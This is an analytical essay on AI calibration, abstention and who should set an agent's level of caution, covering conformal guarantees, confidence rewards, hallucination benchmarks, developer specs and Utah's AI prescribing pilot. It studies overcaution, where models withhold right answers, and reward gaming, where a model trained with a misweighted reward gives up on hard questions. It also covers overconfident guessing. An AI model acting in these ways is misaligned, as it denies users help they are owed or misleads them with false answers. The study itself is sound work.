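The model therefore ranks its answers somewhat better than chance but is badly calibrated. With a loss of 4 for each error and a threshold of 0.8, it gives the 40 answers it rates at 95% and loses 20 points. Correcting the three confidence levels to 70%, 60% and 40% leaves the ranking the same but puts every answer below the threshold, so the model declines every question and scores 0. A second model might assign 58% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is zero, because 58 of the 100 answers are right, but its AUC is 0.5,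 so its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model with corrected levels that still answers every question loses 110 points.

Real models show the same separation. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the open model Qwen3-14B proposed an answer to each TriviaQA question and then judged whether it was true. The system released an answer only if its confidence exceeded 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in another. With the raw confidence, it answered 71% of the questions on average and got 36% of those wrong. After a correction fitted on 500 other questions, it answered 20% and got 23% of those wrong. The AUC was 0.779 both times, so the whole improvement came from calibration.

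Training can also damage calibration without affecting ranking. Moon compared four open models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answer marked as better in each pair. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose by 9 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, removed most of the difference. It divides the scores behind the model's probabilities by a constant, and a constant above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, needed a constant of 4.1 in one experiment. If it gave one of four options a probability of 99% and split the rest evenly, this correction would lower the 99% to 57%.

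### When the questions change

A correction fitted on one set of questions may not suit another. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* took the correction fitted on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into a search engine. The researchers also trained a separate checker on 8,000 of the model's TriviaQA answers. At a threshold of 0.65, anything less than 65% right loses points:

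| Source of confidence | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: right | Natural Questions: answered | Natural Questions: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement, corrected | 40% | 77% | 21% | 37% |
| Trained checker, corrected | 41% | 84% | 15% | 54% |

The "right" columns count only the questions that the system answered. The checker's ranking remained fairly good on Natural Questions, with an AUC of 0.787. The model's own judgement had a slightly lower AUC on TriviaQA, 0.779, yet it gained points there. The checker lost points on Natural Questions because the numbers attached to its ranking were wrong for the new questions.

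A change in difficulty can cause this on its own. Suppose a sign of confidence is four times as common with right answers as with wrong ones. If the model gets half of all questions right, an answer with this sign is right 80% of the time. If it gets only a quarter right, Bayes' rule gives 57%. A correction fitted on the easier questions still gives 80%, because it in effect uses their success rate as a prior. Moon's results fit this account. The correction that did badly when moved from TriviaQA to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, was too cautious when moved the other way. It still clearly beat the instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" at a threshold of 0.5.

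Some of the loss on Natural Questions came from grading errors. The grading program accepted only answers that matched a reference list, and a review of 150 responses found 40 that it had wrongly rejected. After the researchers corrected these errors, the checker's average score on Natural Questions was close to zero, and they couldn't tell whether it was better or worse than always abstaining.

### What conformal methods guarantee

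A conformal method makes a promise about errors without trusting the model's probabilities. The designer collects $n$ questions with known answers and chooses a limit $\alpha$. The method then finds the lowest confidence cutoff at which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers released} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 499 questions and a limit of 5%, the cutoff may let through 24 wrong answers, because (24 + 1)/500 is exactly 5%. If the next question comes from the same source as the others, the chance that the system answers it wrongly is then at most 5%, because the new question is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 500. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the worst case, in which the system answers the new question wrongly. A model with poor ranking gets the same guarantee but has to decline more questions.

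The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. As with CIVeX's limit on harmful actions, a system that answers one question in ten could meet the 5% limit with half of its answers wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* stresses this difference between the error rate over all questions and the error rate over answered questions.

The guarantee fails when the data change, because a new question is no longer equally likely to fall in each of the 500 places. Using the corrected judgement in the table, the system gave wrong answers to about 9% of all questions in TriviaQA and 13% of all those in Natural Questions. If that cutoff had been set on TriviaQA using a conformal method with a 10% limit, the system would have exceeded the limit on Natural Questions, and no one could have detected this from its output. Designers could restore the limit with labelled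 examples of the new questions, but they have no such examples for a truly unfamiliar question.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

A model may have a usable signal of confidence and still decide whether to answer on some other basis, such as the topic or the wording of the question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. GPT-4o first had to choose one of the four, and was right 63.7% of the time. Then it saw the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer. (In fact, all of them did.)

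GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first round predicted which ones, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information. Each extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and at 77% confidence GPT-4o abstained half the time.

However, abstaining raised accuracy only to 69.1% on the questions that GPT-4o still answered. If its answers had stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence. If GPT-4o had answered the same number of questions but chosen those where such a score was highest, its accuracy could have been well over 90%. Confidence was the best predictor of abstention in the experiment, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

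To test for a causal effect, the researchers altered the internal signals of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose inner workings can be inspected. They averaged its signals across 25 high-confidence questions and across 25 low-confidence ones, then took the difference. Without any change, the model abstained on 28.2% of 500 other questions. Adding the difference as the model processed these questions lowered abstention to 7.0% at the strongest setting, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. Using a statistical breakdown, the researchers attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model acted on its confidence.

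The breakdown is less decisive than it looks because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The signal they added was therefore partly a preference for answering, and the "shift in confidence" included the fall in the probability of abstaining. The experiment shows that a signal inside the model controls abstention and that researchers can adjust it. It is weaker evidence that the signal represents the chance of being right. When Gemma went from answering a third of the questions to answering 93%, the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the extra answers were nearly as accurate as the original ones.

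In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, the confidence a model stated in words predicted abstention even after they controlled for the probabilities. Stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a model can decline to answer because of a self-assessment that is less accurate than other information it has.

### Following a stated scoring rule

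Users may be able to partly control a model's caution by stating how confident it must be to answer. In a further round, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold, and it abstained more as the threshold rose. But according to Moon's account of their results, it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so it should have answered all of them. When its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

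Moon's own study, from November 2026, used smaller open models, mainly 12 versions of four models with three to eight billion parameters. The prompt listed the scores as 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and $t$ for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. The prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the value of $t$ did. At $t = 0.75$, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should never produce more answers.

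A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right. Moon tested this by giving the models that probability. Each prompt contained the model's earlier answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and the scoring rule. With a probability of 70%, a model that applied the rule would give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored higher, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31. But when they had to judge their answers without being given the probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

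The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more, abstaining more often as the threshold rose, though not enough to beat always abstaining at the higher thresholds. Moon's findings may therefore have little bearing on the most capable systems, but they show why a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing its chances of being right.

Training on the rule helped in some cases. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which it had not seen, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions at stricter thresholds, as it should, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But the training had tied caution to a particular wording, so adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at 0.75 raised the share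 of questions answered to over 90% in both versions.

Permission to say "I don't know" can also make models too cautious. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) made models guess after each abstention, to measure how many right answers they had withheld. With plain permission, GPT-5 mini abstained on 88% of the PopQA questions it would have got wrong, but also on 53% of those it would have got right. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. *I-CALM*'s own prompt asks for a confidence level, announces a reward for abstaining and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, abstaining on 64% of those it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Releasing only that model's most confident answers worked slightly better, although the prompt did better on average across three models.

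### How grading sets the default

A model's willingness to guess also comes from how developers grade it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. They trace the errors to a problem of classification. Some facts, such as a stranger's middle name, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't memorised them can't tell a true statement from a plausible false one. Grading then determines whether the model guesses or admits that it doesn't know.

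Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions. The first knows 600 answers and declines the rest. The second knows 580 and guesses on the other 420, getting 42 of them right. The second model is right on 62.2% of the questions and the first on 60%, so developers who choose models by accuracy will choose the one that gave 378 false answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0, and an error loses 4, the first model scores 600 and the second $-890$.

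Penalizing errors in training should reverse this, but it may have no effect on a model that hardly ever abstains. Reinforcement learning commonly samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that do better than the others. If all the samples are answers, a larger deduction for answering lowers every reward by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes this point when discussing its 12 training runs, in which rewards that depended on the threshold brought no consistent improvement.

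Developers can instead have the model answer every question, state a confidence $c$, and earn a reward that depends on both. One such reward is $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating $c = p$, which gives it a reason to report its confidence honestly. That maximum is $p^2$, which rises with accuracy, so the model also has a reason to try to answer correctly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that rewards of this type amount to playing the answer-or-abstain game at every threshold at once. A stated confidence of 0.7 counts as answering at every threshold below 0.7 and abstaining at every threshold above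 it. Weighting each threshold $t$ by $2(1-t)$ and summing the results yields exactly the reward above.

Small changes to the reward can destroy the incentive to be right. If a developer doubles the part that concerns confidence, the best expected reward becomes $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. The model can get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, so it does better to give up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on questions about supplied documents, some of which they had removed:

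| Reward | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus confidence | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double weight on confidence | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Confidence only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double weight, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

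Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, since nothing in that reward depends on the stated confidence. The balanced reward led to good calibration and lowered accuracy by at most two or three points across the four datasets. Another theoretically sound reward penalized overconfidence more heavily and cut accuracy on the easier mathematics problems from 53% to 33%. These tests used models of two to four billion parameters. They also marked every abstention as wrong, so they don't show whether the trained models would decline to answer at the right times.

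### Deployed models in late 2026

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched the first version, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to its difficult questions. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

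$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{abstentions}},$$

or the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of holding back.

In the firm's results from October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, even though Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly. Knowing more facts evidently doesn't make a model hold back when it lacks an answer.

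The rate is not the share of answers that are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Combining this with the hallucination rate gives a rough breakdown:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Right among full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
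| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, and gives a wrong answer to 17% of all questions. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 per 100 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores about $-4$, which is worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining on every question.

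The rate also doesn't measure how many right answers a model holds back. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% could come from accurate self-knowledge or from a general reluctance to answer, and distinguishing the two would require making the model guess, as in *I-CALM*. The rate doesn't measure calibration either, because the test doesn't compare stated confidence with results.

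Other companies use "hallucination rate" for different quantities. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same afternoon. The same model could have a rate of 2% on one measure and 59% on another if the first counted errors among all answers to mostly easy questions.

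### From answering to acting

A model that declines to answer questions it is unsure about won't necessarily stop before an action it is unsure about. Of these experiments, the last round by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest to an agent asking for help, because abstaining meant asking a better-informed model for advice. But the model faced no penalty for asking, received no advice, and had nothing to do afterwards.

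A model with one kind of caution may well lack the other. In Moon's tests, caution on one task did not carry over even to another task about the same answers, and one added sentence could remove it. Developers may also want different behaviour in the two settings. Artificial Analysis argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in work such as adding a feature to a program. An agent can run and repair the program, so it usually learns whether a doubtful attempt worked. Training that rewards such attempts could make a model bold in programming but still careful with facts, or it could make the model bolder everywhere.

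Actions also come in sequences, and the risks add up, as they did with the exploding bandit. To be 80% sure of completing 20 independent steps without a mistake, an agent has to be almost 99% sure of each one. Stopping partway can also do damage, for instance if the agent has moved only half of a company's records to a new database. An agent therefore has to judge its chances before it starts and know which steps it can undo. A test of factual recall doesn't measure either of these abilities.

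## Who should choose the level of pessimism

In the last example, the agent had to be almost 99% sure of each step because somebody wanted to be 80% sure of the whole task. Nothing in the agent's data supports 80% over any other figure. A company with good backups might accept a 50% chance of completing the task without error, which requires about 96.6% certainty per step. A company without backups might insist on 99.9%, which requires 99.995% per step. The two companies could agree about the agent's abilities and still have good reason to set it differently.

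### A price on mistakes in every method

The methods described so far all contain a number of this kind:

| Method | Adjustable number | What more caution gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Answer or abstain | Penalty for a wrong answer | Right answers that the system withholds |
| Lower confidence bound | Size of the penalty, $c$ | Good options with few tries |
| Conservative Q-learning | Weight of the penalty, $\alpha$ | Better actions that are rare in the records |
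| Planning for the worst plausible world model | Share of the posterior covered, $\beta$ | Harmless things that the mentor never does |

Data can show how much a designer gives up at each level of pessimism, but whether the trade is worth making depends on how bad the harm is compared with the missed benefit.

For something truly new, several priors are usually defensible, and a designer's choice among them is likely to depend on which mistake the designer fears more. But a prior is still a belief, and it can be wrong. Suppose a designer thinks the new camera is probably fine but gives the bird system a Beta(10,10) prior because mistakes would be embarrassing. The system then reports a 50% chance of being right when its designer would put it at 90%. It would be more honest to keep the prior at 90% and raise the penalty for errors.

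Philosophers of science argued about this in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has therefore judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report its probability and let others decide what to do.

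A chatbot can often follow Jeffrey's advice by giving its answer with a confidence level, such as 85%, and leaving the decision to the user. An agent working overnight on somebody's accounts can't do this, because it has to decide whether 85% is high enough to act.

### Why calibration does not settle it

One reply is that designers can calibrate the system or have it learn the right setting. Take an invented system that is perfectly calibrated. Out of 1,000 questions, it is 98% sure of its answer on 400, 90% sure on 300, 70% sure on 200 and 40% sure on 100. It could use any of four cutoffs:

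| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 392 | 8 | 450 |
| 90% | 662 | 38 | 180 |
| 70% | 802 | 98 | 40 |
| 40% | 842 | 158 | 0 |

The system is equally well calibrated in every row. A conformal method would pick the first row if the designer allowed wrong answers on 1% of all questions, the second row at 5%, and the third at 10%, so someone has to choose the percentage.

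That percentage also implies a ratio between the harm a wrong answer does and the good a right answer does. Answering at 90% confidence is worthwhile only if that ratio is below 9, and declining at 70% is worthwhile only if it is above 2.3. Someone who picks 5% because it is customary has assumed a ratio between 2.3 and 9, probably without noticing.

A system could instead learn from people's behaviour how much weight to give harm, for instance from how often they overrule the system. The designer then has to decide whose behaviour counts and which choices to treat as mistakes. Tuning $\alpha$ by trial also depends on the designer's judgment. Picking the $\alpha$ that earns the highest average reward assumes that the average is what matters, and relies on a reward that already gives harm a weight.

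### The case for the user

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* is a set of three papers from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024). It describes two people, Nate and Kate, choosing where to have dinner. Both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and they agree that they have a 50% chance of getting into the first and are certain of a table at the second. Nate takes the chance, while Kate chooses the certain table. An assistant couldn't pick the right restaurant for either of them from their tastes and the odds alone, because it would also need their attitudes to risk.

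Lara Buchak, a philosopher who works on rational choice, has a formula for this. If an action leads to a better result $y$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to a worse result $x$, its value is

$$x + r(p)\,(y - x),$$

where $r$ describes the person's risk attitude. With $r(p) = p$ this is the ordinary average. With $r(p) = p^2$, the chance of the better result counts for less, so the person is risk-averse. In the answer-or-abstain task, answering is worth $5r(p) - 4$, which is positive when $r(p)$ exceeds 0.8. The first person wants an answer whenever the chance of being right is above 0.8, and the second only above 0.894. At 0.85 they want opposite things from the same system, although they agree about the payoffs and the odds.

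Clatterbuck and colleagues use the term "proxy model" for the view that an agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. A personal assistant works roughly this way, on terms agreed with the client. The main argument for the model is that people have a right to take their own risks, and an agent that takes chances they would refuse isn't really acting for them.

It might seem simpler to have every agent maximise the average, but this also imposes an attitude. Most people prefer a sure \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. Both pairs offer the same exchange, an 11% chance of \$1 million for a 10% chance of \$5 million, so nobody who maximises an average could have both preferences, whatever value they put on the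 money. The economist Maurice Allais described this pattern in 1953, and Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this and later evidence that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations. (Some economists and philosophers still hold that only maximising the average is rational, in which case copying users' attitudes means copying their mistakes.)

A user's attitude to risk is hard to measure. One standard method is a price list, where a person repeatedly chooses between a safe option and a gamble as the gamble's odds improve. The point where they switch to the gamble indicates their attitude. For example, someone who doesn't want answers at 85% confidence but does at 90% has a threshold between the two. But Clatterbuck and colleagues report that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones and that different methods give inconsistent results. They suggest starting with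 a general classification of risk attitudes, without machine learning.

A price list probably doesn't measure the right thing for an unfamiliar situation, because the odds in a price list are known.

 

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish aversion to bad outcomes from aversion to ambiguity, which is a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. The level of pessimism in Cohen and Hutter's agent concerns ambiguity, because it determines how many doubtful world models the agent takes seriously. A person could be relaxed about a coin toss and still not want an agent to experiment with their savings. Other people prefer to ignore very small probabilities, and that preference is incompatible with any safety theorem that depends on one part in two million of the posterior.

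Users also leave a lot unsaid. Wagman (2026) sums up *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* with the line "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A shopper who gives an agent a budget of \$500 has not told it how sure to be before buying from an unknown seller. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the resulting problem for banks, which may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Even a user who states an exact threshold may not get it, because the models in Moon's tests responded only weakly to stated thresholds.

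### The case for the developer

As an alternative, Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the off-the-shelf tool model, in which an agent is a product for getting good results and its developer sets or tightly limits its risk attitude. Car buyers, similarly, don't choose how hard the brakes respond. A developer can see errors across all users, including rare errors that no single user would meet twice, and knows where the system's confidence is unreliable. A user who asks for a threshold of 0.8 may not know that when the system states 90% confidence on pictures from a new camera, it is right only 50% of the time.

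Developers also share responsibility for what their agents do. Reckless agents can expose developers to legal, reputational and moral liability. Such agents can also create what Clatterbuck and colleagues call responsibility gaps, where an agent does harm and nobody can be held accountable. If developers will have to answer for the harm, it seems fair that they have some say over the risk.

But the same liability gives developers interests of their own. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims. A harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit or bad press, while withholding a useful one almost never does, so a developer who fears blame has a reason to make its model too cautious. Competition on accuracy pushes developers the other way, toward models that guess, and neither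 pressure has much to do with what users would want.

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argues against the company's own authority here, because training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its models instead follow a chain of command, even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

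### Caution on someone else's behalf

A developer who doesn't know a user's attitude to risk must still choose a default. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak proposes that someone choosing for another person should assume the most risk-averse reasonable attitude unless they know that person's actual attitude. The reasoning is that people need some assurance before they take risks with what belongs to someone else, though they may risk what is their own. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether AI developers' duty of care to users means they should default to more risk-averse models.

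One difficulty is that somebody has to decide what is "within reason". If the most cautious reasonable attitude is $r(p) = p^2$, the default threshold in the answer-or-abstain task is 0.894, and if it is $r(p) = p^3$, the threshold is 0.928. The rule is also designed to pick an extreme, so the default will be too cautious for most of the people it applies to. That matters less if they can easily change the setting.

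In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that users and developers can reasonably reach different verdicts, because a user faces one decision while a developer's setting governs a huge number of them. If the agent has a 0.85 chance of being right, a single answer has a 15% chance of losing 4 points, and a user with $r(p) = p^2$ would decline. Over 1,000 independent answers, the expected gain is 250 points and the chance of an overall loss is below one in 100,000, which even a very risk-averse developer would accept. The agent should therefore abstain if it stands in for the user and answer if it stands in for the developer.

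The developer's argument for ignoring risk in the long run depends heavily on errors being independent, but copies of one model share their flaws. If all 1,000 answers are right or wrong together, there is a 15% chance of losing 4,000 points, and spreading the risk over many users does not reduce it. Shared errors are most likely in unfamiliar situations, as when a new camera distorts every picture in the same way. So the argument works best for routine questions, where it is least needed.

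Risk aversion can also favor acting over waiting. Suppose a treatment's side effects are certain to lose a patient 5 points, while going without it carries a 20% chance of losing 20. Waiting loses 4 points on average, so someone who goes by averages would wait. Under Buchak's rule with $r(p) = p^2$, waiting is worth $-20 + 0.64 \times 20 = -7.2$, which is worse than $-5$, so the risk-averse person takes the treatment. A developer who applied the rule by making the system abstain more often would make the wrong choice in this case.

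### What developers now prescribe

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

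When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action could have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of silently deciding. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, gives an example from the Spec in which an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. This case is easy because asking takes a minute and a fraudulent payment may be impossible to recover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Somebody still has to decide how serious the consequences must be before the agent should interrupt the user.

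The Spec also limits how far a model may protect users from themselves. A model can point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. This is close to the proxy model. Users also now have more say over risks to others, because they can explicitly override the principle that models should control and communicate side effects. Previously, only OpenAI could override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he notes that Claude Opus assessed it as changing little in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

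Microsoft's draft puts more weight on restraint. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft AI published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026 and that it centres on human control. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. It opened the draft to public consultation, which gives outsiders some influence but leaves the decision with the company.

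Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on rules. It says Claude should take special care before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before them. It also says Claude may report that it can't complete a task as specified, and that this is better than getting round a safeguard. But it says overcaution has real downsides too, and that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically safe.

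Developers write all these documents, including the parts that let users decide, so a developer can take that choice back in the next revision.

### The case for the public

Users and developers can agree on a level of risk even when most of that risk falls on other people. The owner of a driverless car gains from a faster trip, and its maker gains from a satisfied customer, but a pedestrian shares the danger without having agreed to it. Neither the proxy model nor the tool model gives the pedestrian a say in the decision. Laws can, and people have ways to change a law that they don't have with a company's default settings.

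Utah's pilot of AI prescribing is one example of such a decision. In October 2026 the state allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The pilot lasts one year and covers topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes oversight that loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

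The physician is a mentor in the sense used in earlier sections. During the first stage, the AI's proposals are graded before they can hurt anyone. The state can therefore learn how good they are without first taking the risk, which prevents self-confirming avoidance.

Choosing the figures of 100 and 500 means choosing which errors the state is prepared to miss. An error that affects one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of being missed in the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of being missed in the first 500. An error that affects one in 10,000 has a 95% chance of being missed in both stages. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where a rare mistake is unlikely to be serious, but the same stages would give almost no protection against a drug that could kill one patient in 10,000.

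Regulators have weaknesses too. They depend on developers for much of their information, and one rule has to cover people in very different circumstances. Like a nervous developer, they also have an incentive to be overly cautious, because the public blames an agency far more readily for harm from something it approved than for benefits lost to a delayed approval.

### Who pays for overcaution

Too much caution harms people, though they are rarely identified. In the table of cutoffs, raising the cutoff from 90% to 98% prevents 30 wrong answers but withholds 270 right ones. Most people who would have received those right answers never learn what they missed, whereas people who receive wrong answers might find out and complain.

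People with the worst alternatives lose the most from a uniform rule of caution. The answer-or-abstain task gives abstaining a value of zero, which is about right for someone who can see a doctor tomorrow. For someone who would wait months or can't afford the visit, going without an answer might be worth $-2$. Answering is then better when $5p - 4 > -2$, which means the chance of being right exceeds 0.4. A system with a fixed threshold of 0.8 is therefore far too cautious for that person, even though the threshold is correct for someone who can see a doctor tomorrow.

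Utah's pilot is partly a response to this. It aims to improve access and lower costs, according to V101.1's *'AI-Powered Prescriptions' Pilot Program Announced By Medical Company* (2026), and Bruce gives a starting price of \$4.99 a month. But if physicians review only the prescriptions that the AI issues, they won't find patients it wrongly turned away. A regulator who wants to measure both kinds of error has to sample the refusals too, as *I-CALM* did with abstentions.

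People can often appeal against a refusal or ask again elsewhere, while some harms are permanent. This is an argument for extra caution when the harm is irreversible and the refusal can be reversed. It doesn't apply when a patient's condition becomes untreatable during the wait, or when the worst outcome of answering a question is a wrong answer in a quiz.

### Floors, defaults and ranges

Each party has a good claim to part of the decision, so the most plausible arrangement divides it. The law could set a floor for actions that might seriously hurt third parties, such as a minimum confidence of 0.9 before an agent acts without asking. The developer would choose a default at or above the floor, and the user could adjust the setting within a range. There would be little reason for a floor when only the user could lose something and the user could undo the result. OpenAI's chain of command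 already divides decisions in a similar way, except that the company sets the outer boundary where it applies its own limits instead of the law's.

Safety margins can compound when several parties each add their own. If the right penalty for an error is 4 and the regulator, the developer and the user each double it to be safe, the penalty becomes 32 and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.97, which is more cautious than any of them intended. To avoid this, each party has to know what margin the others have already added. Developers could make this possible by publishing their defaults. A record of the user's setting would also help a bank or a court establish what the user had authorised.

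A floor guards only against too little caution. A developer could still ship a system that refuses almost everything, so the law would also need a way to lower the floor when evidence shows that it does more harm than it prevents. Utah's one-year limit gives the state a chance to do this, if somebody has counted the patients the AI turned away.
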